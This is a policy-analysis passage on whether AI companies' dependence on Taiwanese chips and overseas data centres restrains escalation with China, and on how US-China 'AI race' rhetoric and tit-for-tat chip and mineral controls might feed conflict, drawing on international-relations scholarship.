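Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's processors and the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Anthropic has spread its computing among Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but that does little to protect it from a war over Taiwan, because all three depend on TSMC.

In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips, which do a computer's calculations, and that South Korea had the rest. Taiwan's share has probably fallen since then, because TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, including some of Nvidia's. But TSMC expected to have only about 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity in Arizona once it had finished all the factories planned there.

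Nvidia's revenue in the October 2026 quarter was about $1.3 billion a day, so two days without chips to sell would cost it as much revenue as it earned from licensed sales to China in the whole quarter. Stocks of finished chips and the Arizona factory would reduce the loss at first, but a war could last for months and destroy the Taiwanese factories.

An AI developer would feel the loss of new chips more slowly, because the chips already in its data centres would keep working. Suppose it has 100 units of computing power and plans to double that every year, reaching 400 after two years. If a war stopped all deliveries at the start, it would still have 100 units at the end, a quarter of what it planned. But it could charge more for that computing power, because nobody else could get new chips either. A company with a large stock might end up further ahead of start-ups that had none.

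Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of a year's economic output. It put the loss at 16.7 per cent for China and 6.7 per cent for the United States. Nobody can forecast a war's economic effects this precisely, but even half of these losses would leave law firms and banks with much less to spend on AI.

States sometimes keep trading with countries they are fighting. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*, an article on why they do this, points out that some goods take much longer than others to add to an enemy's military power. AI chips would probably be among the first things a government stopped selling, since an army could use them within weeks of delivery. AI companies therefore have little reason to expect their sales to an enemy country to continue, even if trade in clothes or furniture did.

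### Could Taiwan's chips make war more likely?

Reliance on Taiwanese chips makes a war more damaging, but it also gives both governments more to fight over. If American AI depends on TSMC, American officials have an extra reason to defend the island, and Chinese officials have one to want control of it, or at least to stop the chips from reaching America.

Capturing Taiwan's factories would do China little good, because they rely on machines, spare parts and chemicals from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and on engineers who might leave or refuse to work. But China could deprive America of the factories without running them. Taiwan imports more than 95 per cent of its energy, so a blockade could halt production even if the buildings were undamaged.

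Export controls make this danger worse in one respect. Chinese developers can't openly buy the best chips that TSMC makes, and Huawei relies mainly on factories in mainland China. In a blockade, Chinese developers would still lose the chips they rent in Southeast Asia or smuggle in, but their American competitors would lose far more. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about the two countries' relative position in AI might see an advantage in a blockade.

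Any advantage China gained from a war would come with severe damage to the rest of its economy. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, which opened in 1987, so chips did not start the dispute. They are more likely to influence when China acts, and how hard the United States resists, than whether Beijing wants the island. On balance, reliance on Taiwan's chips probably still discourages war, though this depends on Chinese leaders caring more about the total damage than about which side suffers more.

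### Data centres abroad

AI companies also increasingly own property abroad that they can't bring home. Gartzke and Lupu describe Han Dorussen's argument that trade gives countries the most to lose from conflict when the people and equipment behind it can't easily be moved or put to other uses. Most software companies have little of this kind to lose, since they can quickly move their programs to another country. An AI data centre is much harder to move, and industry estimates put its cost at around $50 billion per gigawatt, including the chips.

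A data centre might become useless even if it is far from the fighting, because it relies on undersea cables, imported parts and the host government's permission to operate. In a war between the United States and China, a neutral government could forbid an American company to do military work from its territory, or seize the data centre under pressure from Beijing. Data centres in Japan would also be within range of Chinese missiles.

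The risk to overseas data centres restrains an AI developer less if another company owns them. The Emirati company G42 is building OpenAI's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, so Emirati owners would bear much of the loss. Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon, which own data centres on several continents, have more to lose. Chips make up most of a data centre's cost, and a company with enough warning could ship some of them home. Overseas data centres are therefore a reason for caution, but a much smaller one than the risk to Taiwan.

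### Why trade did not prevent war in 1914

Trade and investment between European countries grew enormously in the forty years before 1914, but they still went to war. Engelsberg Ideas' *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*, a review of a book by the historian William Mulligan, warns that trade and financial links can lead to conflict as well as peace.

Gartzke and Lupu reply that people have misread the First World War. The closely connected countries of Western Europe settled several intense crises before 1914 without war, while the less connected countries of Eastern Europe usually failed to settle theirs peacefully. The fighting in 1914 began between two of the Eastern countries, Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and spread because Germany and Russia had allied themselves with these weaker states. The alliances in effect let states with less to lose decide whether their stronger partners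 went to war.

This is a good explanation of where the war started, but it is less convincing about why it spread. Germany chose to back Austria-Hungary, and Britain and Germany fought each other although they were major trading partners. Trade may have made them more careful in earlier crises, but it did not stop them from fighting once they thought their alliances and security were at stake.

Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, gives a more pessimistic account of the whole period from 1870 to 1938. Her data contain 270 militarised disputes and 14 wars. She finds that extensive economic ties made disputes more likely and had no influence on whether wars occurred. Fourteen wars is a small sample for concluding that trade has no effect on war. The finding about disputes is firmer, although other researchers have questioned how she measured economic ties. She also finds that trade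 is most likely to bring peace when two countries depend on each other about equally, but America and China do not depend on each other equally in advanced chips.

North Korea is a closer match for Serbia than Taiwan, which trades heavily with both China and the United States and would suffer terribly in a war. North Korea is China's treaty ally, has very little trade to lose, and could start a crisis that draws in both powers. No AI company earns anything there, so none has commercial influence over what it does.

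In *What World War I can tell us about international commerce and war*, Gartzke and Lupu (2014) call it "an important if" whether economics and war are related today as they were before 1914.

### Seeing the danger and speaking up

A company that would lose everything in a war can't restrain its government if it doesn't see the war coming. In 1914, London bond prices barely moved for more than three weeks after the assassination in Sarajevo. When bankers did see the danger, they were horrified. David Lloyd George, then in charge of Britain's finances, later recalled the governor of the Bank of England begging him in tears to keep the country out, but Britain declared war within days.

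AI companies are less likely to overlook Taiwan. American law requires listed companies to tell investors about serious risks, and Nvidia has warned for years about tension over the island. Telling a president that his policy is dangerous is much harder, because a company that does so may risk its permits, export licences or government contracts. Anthropic's treatment in 2026, after it refused the Pentagon's terms, gives other executives a good reason to keep quiet. Nvidia did argue with officials over exports to China, but it was asking for permission to sell, and Trump liked its chief executive.

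Many companies would also leave lobbying for peace over Taiwan to others, because peace would benefit Apple, carmakers and banks as well as the AI industry. A defence contract benefits one company, which therefore has a strong reason to lobby for it. Fordham points out that some groups can gain from less foreign trade and may promote hostile relations to get it. An AI developer that wants its government to shut out Chinese competitors could be one of them, even though a war would hurt it badly.

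The companies that would lose from escalation are much larger than those that would gain, which is some reason for optimism. Nvidia earned more in a single quarter of 2026 than Lockheed Martin, the largest arms maker, earned in all of 2024. Size helps companies influence tax legislation and export licences, but it may help much less in a military crisis, when presidents listen mostly to generals and intelligence officials. Copeland goes further, saying that domestic politics "hardly ever" matters in decisions about war and peace. Fordham doubts this, because domestic politics also determines who makes those decisions. Before Pearl Harbor, for example, assassinations and other pressures helped leave Japan with leaders willing to risk a war that many of them expected to lose. If Fordham is right, companies could affect the risk of war more through the politicians they help elect than through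 anything they say once a crisis begins.

### When winning matters more than revenue

The argument so far assumes that AI companies want to protect their income. Some of their leaders may care more about gaining a decisive lead, meaning one that rivals could never overcome. If advanced AI could give one company or country such a lead, this year's sales would hardly matter by comparison.

Suppose an AI developer expects ordinary profits of 100 over the next decade and thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 10,000. Its prospects are then worth 2,100, almost all of it from the prize. A confrontational government policy that raised the chance of winning by one percentage point would be worth another 100 to the company, as much as ten years of ordinary profit.

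If a war would leave the company with nothing, each extra percentage point of war risk costs it 21, so it would still favour the policy if that risk rose by four points. Without the prize, the company would gain nothing from the policy and would have reason to object to any added risk of war. With such a prize at stake, a company could support dangerous policies even if it had no military customers and earned half its revenue abroad.

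Dario Amodei has described something close to this prize for countries. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that democracies should use AI to gain robust military superiority while limiting their adversaries' access to chips, and then offer the benefits of AI to countries that cooperate. AI developers' spending also fits the idea. Anthropic, for example, spent more on computing in 2025 than it earned. But young companies often spend heavily to grow, and expecting a large market would explain the spending just as well.

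The need for chips somewhat weakens the objection. Even a developer that cares only about building the most powerful AI needs TSMC's factories to keep running while it is still buying chips. It would have more reason to support tighter export controls, which slow its Chinese competitors without cutting off its own supply, than to support a war. That could change if it believed it already had enough computing power to win.

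A decisive lead may also be impossible if Abiri is right that advantages in AI disappear within months, and a company that expects this has to care about its ordinary customers. The executives who talk most about the power of advanced AI have also called for a slowdown, which suggests they fear what happens if everyone tries to win. But two developers with identical customers could behave very differently if one expects a decisive lead and the other expects a crowded market, and a company's accounts don't show which it expects.

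### Where the argument fits best

| Kind of firm | What it would lose if trade with China closed | What it would lose in a war over Taiwan | How well the restraint argument fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Large potential sales | Most of their supply | Best |
| Cloud providers | Chinese customers who rent computing abroad | New chips and some overseas data centres | Well |
| AI developers | Very little, if they already stay out of China | Growth in computing power; cheap borrowing | Well for war, poorly for pressure short of war |
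| Defence-technology firms | Very little | Chips and parts, but with new orders to compensate | Poorly |
| Classic arms makers | Some materials, such as rare earths | Some parts, but with new orders to compensate | Poorly |

Chip makers are the only group with strong reasons to oppose both a trade rupture and a war. Even Nvidia's interest in trade has weakened for now, because it has more orders than it can fill. A war would badly hurt AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but they could gain from many of the steps that come before one, including bans on Chinese models and tighter limits on chips. Unlike an arms maker, they have no commercial reason to want the conflict itself, but they may still support measures that make it more likely if they think each one is safe by itself.

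This restraint could also weaken as companies protect themselves against a war. Opening advanced chip factories in Arizona is a sensible precaution, but each one makes a war over Taiwan less damaging to Nvidia and its customers, which gives them less reason to argue for peace.

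## Why race rhetoric might increase escalation

Fear of a war over Taiwan will restrain an AI developer's race rhetoric only if the developer believes that what it says at home could make war more likely. A company fighting a safety bill in California has little reason to consider this. It is sure to benefit if the bill fails, while any harm its rhetoric does to relations with China is uncertain, distant and shared with everyone else.

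This is why AI developers could be stronger drivers of escalation than arms makers without wanting a war, or even a defence contract. The argument has four steps:

1. A company claims that a domestic rule would lose the race with China.
2. Officials make the race part of national strategy.
3. China's leaders read the strategy as a plan to hold their country down, and respond.
4. Americans take the response as proof that the race was real.

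Arms makers told scare stories to sell particular weapons, and listeners knew they wanted the sale. An AI company has a reason to repeat its claims about a race whenever anyone proposes a rule. It may also sound more disinterested than an arms maker, because it isn't asking the government to buy weapons.

### How one industry's claim becomes a national belief

In his 1991 book *Myths of Empire*, the political scientist Jack Snyder tried to explain why great powers adopt aggressive policies that damage them. He argued that some groups gain a lot from such a policy, while the harm falls on the whole country. No group is strong enough to get its way alone, so several trade support, and each gets the programme it cares about most. To win public support for the combined programmes, they exaggerate foreign dangers and promise that toughness will make the country safer. They often know more than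 their audience and have friends in government, so few people can contradict them.

Snyder's clearest cases include Germany before 1914. The navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, and landowners wanted tariffs on imported grain. The fleet alarmed Britain and the tariffs angered Russia, so the two programmes together helped give Germany more enemies than either would have made alone. Leaders also came to believe the stories they or their predecessors had told to win support, which Snyder calls blowback.

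*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Snyder's book and compares the technology industry's lobbying with his cases. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, looks rather like one of the packages he describes. It offered developers fewer rules, data-centre builders faster permits, exporters government help and defence-technology firms more military business. It also promised tighter enforcement of chip export controls, which Anthropic wanted and Nvidia did not. The race with China was the only reason that applied to all of these measures.

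The claim had reached officials years earlier. Responsible Statecraft recounts that in 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a body set up by Congress, warned that America would probably lose its lead to China within a decade unless it acted. The commission's chairman was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The AI Now Institute notes that when the commission closed that October, its leaders founded a private organisation with the same goals, the Special Competitive Studies Project. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told that organisation's conference that America had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips but now needed "as large of a lead as possible".

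A speech at Schmidt's conference is evidence of close contact, but it doesn't show that Schmidt changed Sullivan's mind. Some of the people who influenced Biden's officials also fit Snyder's theory badly. Transformer describes a group of researchers who thought that AGI might arrive soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Their main funder, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, had links to OpenAI and Anthropic, but many of these researchers were probably motivated more by their beliefs about AGI than by financial interest.

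Snyder expected democracies to resist such myths better than Imperial Germany did, because more groups can argue back. Some evidence supports this. In 2021 technology lobbyists argued that breaking up large companies would help China, but Biden said in his order on competition that July that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. In 2025 the Senate also voted 99–1 to keep state AI laws. Anthropic and Nvidia publicly contradict each other on chip exports, which is healthier than the silence Snyder's coalitions depended on.

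### Threats that outsiders can't check

Threats are easiest to exaggerate when the public can't see them. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins found that influential reports warning of catastrophic cyberattacks on the United States offered little evidence that an outsider could verify, often because the details were secret. Journalists and politicians then repeated the claims, and the repetition made them sound established. Brito and Watkins compared this with the campaign for the Iraq war, when the press passed on officials' claims about weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

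Brito and Watkins also complained that the warnings lumped together vandalism, crime, spying and war. People could then treat an ordinary data theft as evidence that an enemy was about to shut down the power grid. Race rhetoric about AI is similar when it presents a good Chinese chatbot as evidence of a coming military defeat.

Some of the same organisations took part in the debates about cyber war and AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published one of the cyber reports that Brito and Watkins criticised. In 2010 Mike McConnell, a former intelligence chief then working for Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor that sold cyber defence to the government, wrote that America was losing a cyber war. In 2017, according to Transformer, Booz Allen and CSIS were behind a sponsored magazine article that compared the importance of the AI contest to that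 of the space race. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* likens talk about AGI to the older talk about cyberspace, but describes the AGI talk as even more apocalyptic.

Cyberattacks did become a serious problem after 2011. Foreign spies broke into federal agencies' computer systems, and criminals stopped a major American fuel pipeline. The earlier warnings were therefore partly right, even though they went beyond the facts known at the time. Brito and Watkins had objected to that lack of evidence but had not claimed that there was no danger.

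Countries can count a rival's missiles much more easily than they can assess its AI. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap", claiming that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. Satellite photographs helped American intelligence cut its estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers. A satellite can also find a data centre, but it can't show whether the computers inside are training a weapon, a customer-service model or nothing.

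Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI could make it harder for rivals to compare their military strength. A government that sees its rival has twice as many tanks may decide not to fight. But neither side can easily tell whose software controls a swarm of drones better, except by fighting. If both expect to win, they are less likely to settle. Scharre also sees a reason for hope, because AI may help governments spot preparations for a surprise attack.

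Civilian progress makes a rival's military capability even harder to estimate. The Pentagon uses versions of the models that office workers use, so Chinese planners can't safely ignore a new commercial release from OpenAI. American officials have the same problem with DeepSeek. A cautious government will assume the worst, and its preparations will look threatening to the other side. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, which can arise even when neither side lies.

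Overestimating a rival's progress can lead a government to take risks it would otherwise avoid. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points to evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the past. It recommends that any government AGI project put serious resources into finding out how advanced Chinese AI is, for example by tracking data centres' electricity use.

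### From chip controls to mineral controls

The dispute over chips and minerals is the best available test of the four steps, because both governments published rules with clear dates. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department required licences to sell China advanced AI chips and many of the machines used to make them. It said China was using such chips for weapons, military decisions and surveillance.

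The first step of the argument is mostly missing here. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the controls to several officials and researchers, including Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. AI developers did not need the controls to defeat a safety rule, since Congress was not close to passing one and ChatGPT's release was almost eight weeks away. The companies most directly affected lost business. Lam Research, which makes chip-making machines, expected the rules to cost it at least $2 billion in 2023. People from the technology industry had some part in the idea, since the commission that Schmidt chaired had recommended tighter controls on such machines. But the makers of chips and chip-making machines were not asking for these rules.

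China's leaders treated the controls as evidence of hostile intent. The day after they were announced, the foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. In March 2023 Xi Jinping said that Western countries, led by the United States, were pursuing the "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Beijing then began to restrict exports of minerals that American factories and armed forces need.

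| Washington's step | Beijing's next steps | What American companies wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: licences for AI chips and chip-making machines | December 2022: a complaint to the World Trade Organization | Chip and machine makers wanted to keep their Chinese sales |
| Early 2023: an agreement with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict machines | May: limits on buying chips from America's Micron. July: licences for gallium and germanium | Chip makers wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits |
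| 17 October 2023: limits on the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China | 20 October 2023: licences for more kinds of graphite | The chip industry had asked for no new restrictions |
| 2 December 2024: limits on fast memory, and 140 more names on a blacklist | 3 December 2024: a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to America | Machine makers wanted looser terms |
| 2 April 2025: steep tariffs | 4 April 2025: tariffs, and licences for seven rare earths | Technology companies sought exemptions |
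| 29 September 2025: the blacklist extended to majority-owned subsidiaries | 9 October 2025: controls on foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Exporters wanted to avoid tracing every customer's owners |

U.S. officials wanted to slow China's military and its most advanced AI, while companies mainly wanted to sell. When companies found ways around the export rules, officials kept tightening them. Their aims partly overlapped in early 2023, because the American chip industry had asked the government to get allies to adopt similar rules. But the industry wanted to keep foreign firms from taking its customers, and it would have preferred looser rules for everyone.

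Some AI developers later supported export controls. By the time Anthropic asked for tighter ones in early 2025, China had already banned the sale of three minerals to the United States. Anthropic's support may have helped keep the controls in place, but it can't have started the exchange of trade restrictions.

Retaliation is the most likely explanation for several of the American and Chinese steps, because they came so close together, sometimes only a day or two apart. China produces about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium, which is used in military radar as well as phone chargers. China's October 2025 rules went further. Beijing said it would review rare-earth exports case by case if they were for the most advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses, a method much like Washington's.

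However, Beijing was responding to rules and tariffs, and no mineral control in the table clearly followed a speech or advertisement about the AI race. Beijing imposed the April 2025 controls in response to tariffs on most of the world's goods, which had little to do with AI. It would probably have restricted some minerals even if no AI company had mentioned China.

The fourth step, in which the response seems to confirm the claim, is easier to find. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the controls raised costs for Chinese developers, and how DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia had made to comply with the first controls. After R1 impressed observers worldwide, the White House's David Sacks cited it as a reason to drop safety rules, while several analysts used it to argue for tighter export controls. China's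 mineral controls had a similar effect. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries meant to secure the supply chain for AI, and China's hold over minerals was one of the best arguments for it.

Retaliation can also make a government back down. After China's rare-earth controls of April 2025, carmakers ran short of magnets. In July Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked this to the deal over magnets. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the decision angered Washington's national security experts. That October Trump and Xi agreed to suspend their latest controls for a year. The exchange escalated into economic coercion, but it also gave both sides a reason to bargain.

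Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese responses as a snowball effect, in which a cornered China will look for leverage in security flash points, potentially including the Taiwan Strait. This is a forecast, and Beijing has so far gained leverage from its mineral controls, which are much less risky than a military crisis.

### What China says it wants

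China's AI+ plan sets adoption targets for the latest AI devices and agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It doesn't mention AGI. Transformer reports that China's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Even the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like the end of a race.

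China's ambitions in AI are still large. Its 2017 plan aimed to make it a world leader by 2030. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Bank of China's January 2025 announcement of 1 trillion yuan in support for the AI industry over five years, and reports that China's authorities have told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. A country can want to lead in AI without believing that one laboratory will win everything, but the travel warning is the kind of secretive measure one would expect if mistrust were growing.

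Chinese officials and scientists use competitive language too. Abiri quotes Xi telling the Politburo in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In a February 2025 article for the Communist Party's newspaper, the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". At the UN in July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and maliciously obstructing others' development. Zhang spoke nine months after the US chip controls, but Xi's remark came four years before them, so American policy can't explain all of this language.

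Chinese companies generally sound more ambitious about AI than about beating America. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only the start and that the eventual goal was superintelligence. That is as ambitious as any goal in Silicon Valley, but he presented it mainly as a business opportunity. Chinese companies also have less need to campaign in public, because they can talk to officials privately. Abiri warns that policy debates in Beijing are hard to see from outside, so the lack of Chinese advertisements about a race is weak evidence of what executives tell officials in private.

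Beijing has eased rules partly to help its own AI industry. Its final 2023 rules on generative AI were much softer than the draft, and Abiri cites scholars who connect this to international competition. The reasoning is similar to the American argument against regulation, but Beijing kept binding rules.

Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the American Action Plan came out in July 2025. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, told second-hand, but it suggests that race rhetoric could do harm without making anyone more aggressive, by weakening the people on the other side who want restraint.

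The Chinese government's public reply was more diplomatic. Days after the plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang told the conference that China wanted to set up a global organisation for AI cooperation. The proposal was also a bid for influence, since it let China look like the reasonable power. Still, a government that read the plan as declaring a race could have announced a crash programme instead.

American talk may have had a clearer effect in the case of Nvidia's H20 chip. That July, Lutnick said on television that America was not selling China its best chips and wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August that some Chinese leaders found this insulting and that regulators began to discourage purchases. Beijing also summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the chips had a hidden way for outsiders to control them, which Nvidia denied.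 The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) expected a harder push for self-sufficiency to follow. Lutnick was defending sales to China with an argument close to Nvidia's own, so race rhetoric can provoke a rival even when the speaker wants more trade.

### The self-fulfilling prophecy

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that comes true because people act on it. For example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make customers withdraw their money, causing it to fail.

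Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applies this idea to AI. He calls the story of a race towards decisive dominance a "dangerous fiction" and warns that it could become self-fulfilling. If Washington prepares to dominate the world with AGI because it wrongly thinks Beijing is trying to do so, Beijing may decide it has to try. He and Stephen Cave had warned years earlier, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that the rhetoric might increase the risk of conflict, though they also said it reflected real changes in strategy. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar warning from a 2026 set of Cambridge essays.

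Some of the race rhetoric has reached official documents. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, says the US government now treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

A false belief does more harm when governments react strongly to each other. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson studied arms races this way. In a simplified example, talk of a race leads Washington to take hostile steps worth 8 on some scale. If each side answers the other's latest step with one half as large, Beijing adds 4, Washington adds 2, and so on, until the total reaches 16. If each answer is 90 per cent as large, the total reaches 80, and at 10 per cent it stays just below 9. A company with little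 influence could therefore do serious damage if the governments react strongly to each other, but almost none if they barely react.

A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's sense, starts with a false belief. China and America were already technological rivals before AI companies began saying so, but the claim that Beijing is rushing towards superintelligence was much more doubtful, which makes it the better candidate for such a prophecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds no sign yet of the secrecy and controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, but warns that China might feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

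American products may also worry Beijing more than American speeches do. China published its 2017 plan two months after a program from Google's DeepMind beat the world's best Go player. The Politburo first stressed the importance of general AI in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If Chinese leaders decide to race, they may be reacting mostly to what American companies have built. AI developers would then still be driving the race, but stopping the rhetoric would not help much.

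### Would the rivalry exist anyway?

The American and Chinese governments were competing over chips before companies began to warn of an AI race. China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014. The next year, Washington stopped Intel from supplying processors for Chinese supercomputers because it thought China was using the machines for nuclear weapons research. Beijing had learned the strategic value of minerals by 2010, when rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped during a territorial dispute. These events make it very unlikely that AI companies created the rivalry, but the companies could still have made it worse.

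The United States and China also have military reasons to want better AI. China's armed forces have talked for years about "intelligentised" warfare, and in 2022 Xi called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities. An official who warns about this is not exaggerating the threat. According to the Lowy Institute, Chinese laboratories are persistently pursuing the American ones, though the gap varies. The institute doubts that the first country to reach superintelligence would keep a monopoly for long. On that view, China is a real competitor, but race rhetoric exaggerates what the winner would gain.

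An accurate warning can provoke a rival as much as a false one. If the United States restricts chip exports to China because the Chinese army really does use the chips, China still loses access to them. The warning's accuracy matters more for deciding whether the policy is worth the risk of escalation, and for judging the people who proposed it.

The strongest reply may be that much of the competition is commercial, and a country doesn't need to threaten anyone to sell more chatbots in Brazil. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a military victory, which requires keeping the technology from others, from an economic one, which is more like a race to secure oil. Many of Trump's officials have seemed to want the economic kind. Transformer quotes Sacks saying that winning means the world runs on American technology, and reports that Sriram Krishnan,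 another White House adviser, dismissed the idea that AGI is close. Scharre prefers to call the military side an "adoption competition", because AI takes only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget.

The mineral controls make this less reassuring. They began in a contest over technology and trade, and they cut off materials that armies need. Commercial competition can become economic coercion when one side depends on the other for something it can't quickly replace.

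The two accounts predict different things, and the record so far gives each some support.

| Evidence to look for | If race rhetoric drives escalation | If the states' own rivalry drives it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Beijing reacts to | Speeches and plans, even without new rules | Rules, tariffs and military moves | Mostly rules and tariffs; the H20 is a partial exception |
| Who worried first | Officials change their views after companies lobby them | Officials already held those views | Officials and researchers led on chips; companies pushed hard against AI rules |
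| What happens when Washington loosens controls | Beijing relaxes too, unless mistrust lasts | Beijing keeps building its own supply | Beijing restricted imports of the H200 |
| Where China puts its computing power | Into a central AGI project, after America talks of a race | Wherever its own plans need it | No sign of a central project |

The H200 result is hard to interpret because Beijing's wariness of American chips could predate the export controls or result from them. Dated records of what Chinese officials told one another before and after October 2022 would help settle this. Snyder could use the German government's files because historians gained access to them after Germany's defeat. Evidence from the American companies could become public much sooner if Congress demanded their letters and messages, as the Nye Committee did with the munitions makers.
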